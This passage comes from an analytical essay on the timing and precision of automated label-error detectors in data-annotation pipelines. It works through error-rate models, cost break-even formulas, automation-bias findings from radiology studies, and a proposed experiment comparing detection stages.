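Annotators and reviewers together miss 2% of the easy errors (0.1 × 0.2) and 56% of the hard ones (0.7 × 0.8), an average of 29%. Without a detector, the final error rate is therefore 0.15 × 0.29 = 4.4%, compared with 3% in the simple model.

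If a detector's misses were unrelated to people's, the share of errors missed by both would be 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.145. For detector A, the covariance between the two is +0.108, so the share is 0.253 and the final error rate is 3.8%. For detector B, the covariance is −0.108, so the share is 0.037 and the final error rate is 0.6%.

A third detector that catches every easy error and 60% of the hard ones has a recall of 80%, but it leaves 1.7% of the labels wrong, about three times as many as detector B. So recall on the errors that people miss can matter more than overall recall. Strigini and colleagues similarly note that software could be very useful if it found the cancers that doctors usually overlook, even if it did much worse on the others.

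Unfortunately, detectors are probably more like A than B. For example, errors that take an understanding of the labelling rules to spot are hard for both annotators and automated judges. *Detecting Errors in AI-Generated Annotations* notes that an AI judge tends to be confidently wrong on the examples that contain annotation errors. Its method, SAGE, shows the judge a few similar examples before it scores each label, which improved error detection on text generation, image captioning and classification.

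*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) provides a clearer measurement of shared failures, though in software that wasn't checking labels. It tested 48 AI-written versions of a program and found 429 cases of coincident failure, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. This shows that separately produced systems can have many failures in common.

Since the detector and people find the same errors hard to catch, a difference in the detector's recall between stages also doesn't prove that timing affects the finished dataset. Detector A catches 50% of the errors at T0 but only 13% of those that remain at T2, because people have already corrected nearly all the easy ones. The final error rate is 3.8% whether the detector runs at T0 or T2. When the detector runs first, it removes most of the easy errors, and the annotators' detection rate falls from 60%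 to 36% even though they work just as carefully.

### When an early check changes how people work

Annotators may work less carefully if they know that a detector has already checked the labels. Suppose the 50% detector runs at T0 and the annotators' detection rate therefore falls from 60% to 40%. The final error rate in the simple model is then 2.25% instead of 1.5%. If the annotators' rate falls to 20%, the final error rate is 3%, the same as without the check.

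Medical studies suggest that this kind of reliance can be strong. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) describe how readers of breast X-rays miss more cancers and raise more false alarms when detection software fails. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

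These figures aren't estimates of a label check's effect, because the radiologists saw a specific wrong answer, whereas an annotator would see only that a label hadn't been flagged. Beck and colleagues also found no sign that trust built up quickly. Participants whose first three suggestions were all correct performed about as well on the next seven as those whose first three were all wrong. Participants' opinion of AI in general mattered more, and those with a favourable view missed more errors.

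Beck and colleagues found that people reported fewer errors when they had to enter the correct value themselves, but they also rejected fewer correct values, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Detection rates therefore depend partly on how much work a correction requires. A check could also make annotators more careful, as the warnings about curb ramps apparently did in *LabelAId*.

### The precision an early check needs

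Even when timing has no effect on quality, it can change the cost. Suppose that a correct flag saves an amount *s* compared with finding the error later, and that a false alarm costs *c*. If *P* is the detector's precision, the average saving per flag is

*P* × *s* − (1 − *P*) × *c*

An early check therefore saves money only if

*P* > *c* / (*s* + *c*)

If *s* and *c* are equal, more than half of the flags must be right. Kothari and colleagues don't calculate this threshold.

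In the driving-scene results in *AutoVDC*, a fine-tuned VLM raised the precision of the object detector's proposals from 0.19 to 0.78, moving it from below the break-even point to above it. If a correct flag saves as much as a false alarm costs (*s* = *c*), a thousand unfiltered flags would produce a net loss of 620*c*, while a thousand filtered flags would produce a net gain of 560*c*. The unfiltered flags would break even if *s* were about 4.3 times *c*, and the filtered flags if *s* were about 0.28 times *c*.

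Filtering discards some correct flags, lowering recall from 0.86 to 0.77. In 10,000 annotations with 1,500 errors, the VLM would reject 135 correct flags and about 5,200 false alarms. Keeping all the flags would be better only if a correct flag saved more than 38 times the cost of a false alarm. This comparison excludes the cost of running the VLM on almost 6,800 flags.

The type of rule a check enforces can matter as much as when the check runs. RE-AD checks formatting, simple rules and subjective rules all while annotators are still working. If a false alarm wastes as much as a correct flag saves (*c* = *s*), the first two kinds of check would be worth running, but the subjective checks would not, because their precision was only 0.40 in the benchmark by Malreddy and colleagues. They would be worth running if a false alarm wasted less than two thirds of what a correct flag saves. Letting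 annotators dismiss suggestions easily lowers *c*.

Precision gives T0 an advantage that Kothari and colleagues don't mention. More labels are wrong at that stage, so a larger share of the flags should be right. The next table applies the VLM's recall of 0.77 and its false positive rate of 3.8% to the error rates in the simple model, for 10,000 labels:

| Stage | Error rate before the check | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Precision | Errors left at the end |
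|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | 15% | 1,155 | 326 | 78% | 69 |
| T1 | 6% | 462 | 360 | 56% | 69 |
| T2 | 3% | 231 | 372 | 38% | 69 |

The T2 check has the lowest precision, but it reaches the same final quality with the fewest flags to review, about 600 compared with almost 1,500 at T0. If each flag takes a separate minute of someone's time, T2 requires the least labour. T0 requires less only if the annotator would have examined the label anyway, so that the flag adds little work, or if catching the error early saves work later.

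### What a correct flag saves

*s* is the cost of finding and fixing the error later minus the cost of fixing it now. It is less than the full cost of annotation and review because someone usually still has to fix a flagged label.

In some tasks, this difference may be close to zero. Beck and colleagues' participants spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 seconds on right ones. They evidently spent most of that time reading the table, which they had to do either way, so removing the errors beforehand would have saved hardly any time. Redrawing a mask takes much longer than correcting a number, so *s* is probably larger for segmentation.

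Larger savings are possible if people never see the labels that pass. *SAM 3* reports such a system, in which fine-tuned VLMs check machine-made masks and people correct the ones that fail. It measured annotation speed on food and drink images, a type neither the VLMs nor the segmentation model had trained on. The VLMs made annotation about five times as fast for phrases with no match in the image, but only 36% faster for phrases with a match. Phrases with no match made up 88.5% of the dataset, which helps explain why overall speed doubled.

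For video, people took longer when they started from the machine's masks, averaging 3,221 seconds per phrase instead of 2,307, although they marked 9% more objects. This shows that machine labels don't always reduce the work. It isn't evidence against automated checks, because people still did all the checking.

Skipping human checks makes the detector's recall much more important, because nobody corrects the errors it misses. Suppose people see only the labels flagged at T0 and fix all the errors among them. A detector with a recall of 0.77 would then leave 0.15 × 0.23 = 3.5% of the labels wrong. This is slightly worse than the 3% that annotators and reviewers leave without a detector, but people would look at only 15% of the labels.

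In the simple model, people together catch 80% of the errors, so a detector must catch more than 80% to replace their checks on unflagged labels without lowering quality. At a recall of 90%, the final error rate would be 1.5%. The largest savings from early checking therefore require a good detector, and either a machine that seldom misses objects entirely or a detector that catches those misses.

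### The dispute over method and timing

The argument for improving the method first is that a better detector at any stage will outperform a worse one at the best stage. Kothari and colleagues find this objection partly convincing. They agree that a better method matters more than better timing if detection rates vary a lot between methods and little between stages.

On KITTI, fine-tuning raised the recall of *AutoVDC* with the Llama model from 0.45 to 0.92 on the same planted errors, which is direct evidence that methods vary a lot. In the simple model, the higher recall would lower the final error rate from 1.65% to 0.24%. Nobody has shown a comparable difference from moving one detector between stages.

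Kothari and colleagues reply that timing is often easier to change, since moving a check doesn't require a new model. They also argue that a project can improve both the timing and the detector, and that equal detection rates at every stage are only an assumption. They conclude that timing deserves study alongside method quality, but don't claim that it matters more.

The point about cost is reasonable when a detector already works at several stages. A VLM judge often does, but confident learning at T0 needs a classifier trained on other, trusted labels. An earlier check can also limit which methods can be used. RE-AD has to respond within seconds, which rules out the slower version that was better at subjective rules. Some improvements to the method also take little work, such as giving a judge similar examples or a clearer definition.

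Combining stages is less useful than the equations suggest if the detector repeats its mistakes. In the example where annotators add errors to 2% of the labels, running the 50% detector at both T0 and T1 leaves an error rate of 1.25% if the two runs are independent. But if the detector always classifies an unchanged label the same way, the second run catches only new errors, and the final rate is 2.0%, the same as with one run at T1.

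Kothari and colleagues estimate that checking at both stages has a relative cost of 2.2, compared with 1.2 for T1 alone. In this case, the project would pay almost twice as much for no improvement in quality. A different detector at the second stage might be worth the money, particularly if it caught errors that people and the first detector tend to miss.

Kothari and colleagues say the strongest objection is that they have no experimental evidence. They largely accept it, and describe their model as theoretical and its parameters as illustrative. They respond that researchers can't compare the effects of timing across studies until papers report when each check took place, and that reporting this takes almost no effort. This is a good reason to report timing and test its effects, but it doesn't yet justify expecting early checks to work better.

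### An experiment that could decide

Kothari and colleagues call for experiments that run the same detectors on the same data at T0, T1 and T2, using true labels to measure how many errors each run catches.

The first is inexpensive. Researchers would run an ordinary labelling project and save a copy of the labels at each of its three stages. Experts would separately establish the true labels using written rules. The researchers would run every detector on all three copies. This would show how recall and precision change between stages, and whether the remaining errors came from the machine, the annotators or the reviewers.

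But saved copies can't show how people would have responded to the flags. They also can't settle the effect on final quality, since detector A's recall differed greatly between stages while the final error rate stayed the same. The second part therefore has to involve people working with the flags. With a weaker and a stronger detector, it needs seven groups:

- one group without a detector
- three groups with the weaker detector, at T0, T1 or T2
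- three groups with the stronger detector, at T0, T1 or T2

All groups would label the same images with the same instructions, and the researchers would assign annotators and reviewers to groups at random. Nobody should label the same image twice, because they might remember it. The rules for handling a flag should also be the same at each stage, because otherwise a difference in who fixes the errors could look like an effect of timing.

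The researchers would record the final error rate, the time people spent on each label and flag, and the cost of running the detectors. They should include time spent on false alarms and repeated reviews, which is easy to leave out. They should also record the order in which people saw the images, which Beck and colleagues' software didn't track.

The comparison should use the machine's own errors, at the rate they naturally occur. Strigini and colleagues warn that trials of cancer-detection software include a much higher proportion of cancers than doctors see in practice, which may change how doctors behave. An annotator who finds an error in one of every three labels may likewise stay more alert than one who finds an error in one of every fifty.

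The experiment would have to be large. Distinguishing a final error rate of 2.5% from one of 2.0%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes about 13,800 labels per group. Mistakes by the same person tend to be related, which raises the number needed. Beck and colleagues allowed for this by planning a sample 25% larger, which here would mean about 17,000 labels per group and 120,000 in total. Distinguishing 2.5% from 1.6%, the two detectors' rates at T0 in the earlier example, takes about 3,900 labels per group before that adjustment.

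Comparing the two detectors at the same stage would measure the effect of a better method, and comparing the same detector at different stages would measure the effect of timing. The method would clearly matter more than the timing if, for the same total cost, the stronger detector left fewer errors at its worst stage than the weaker detector did at its best. If the final error rates were the same at every stage, the choice of when to check would depend only on the recorded costs.
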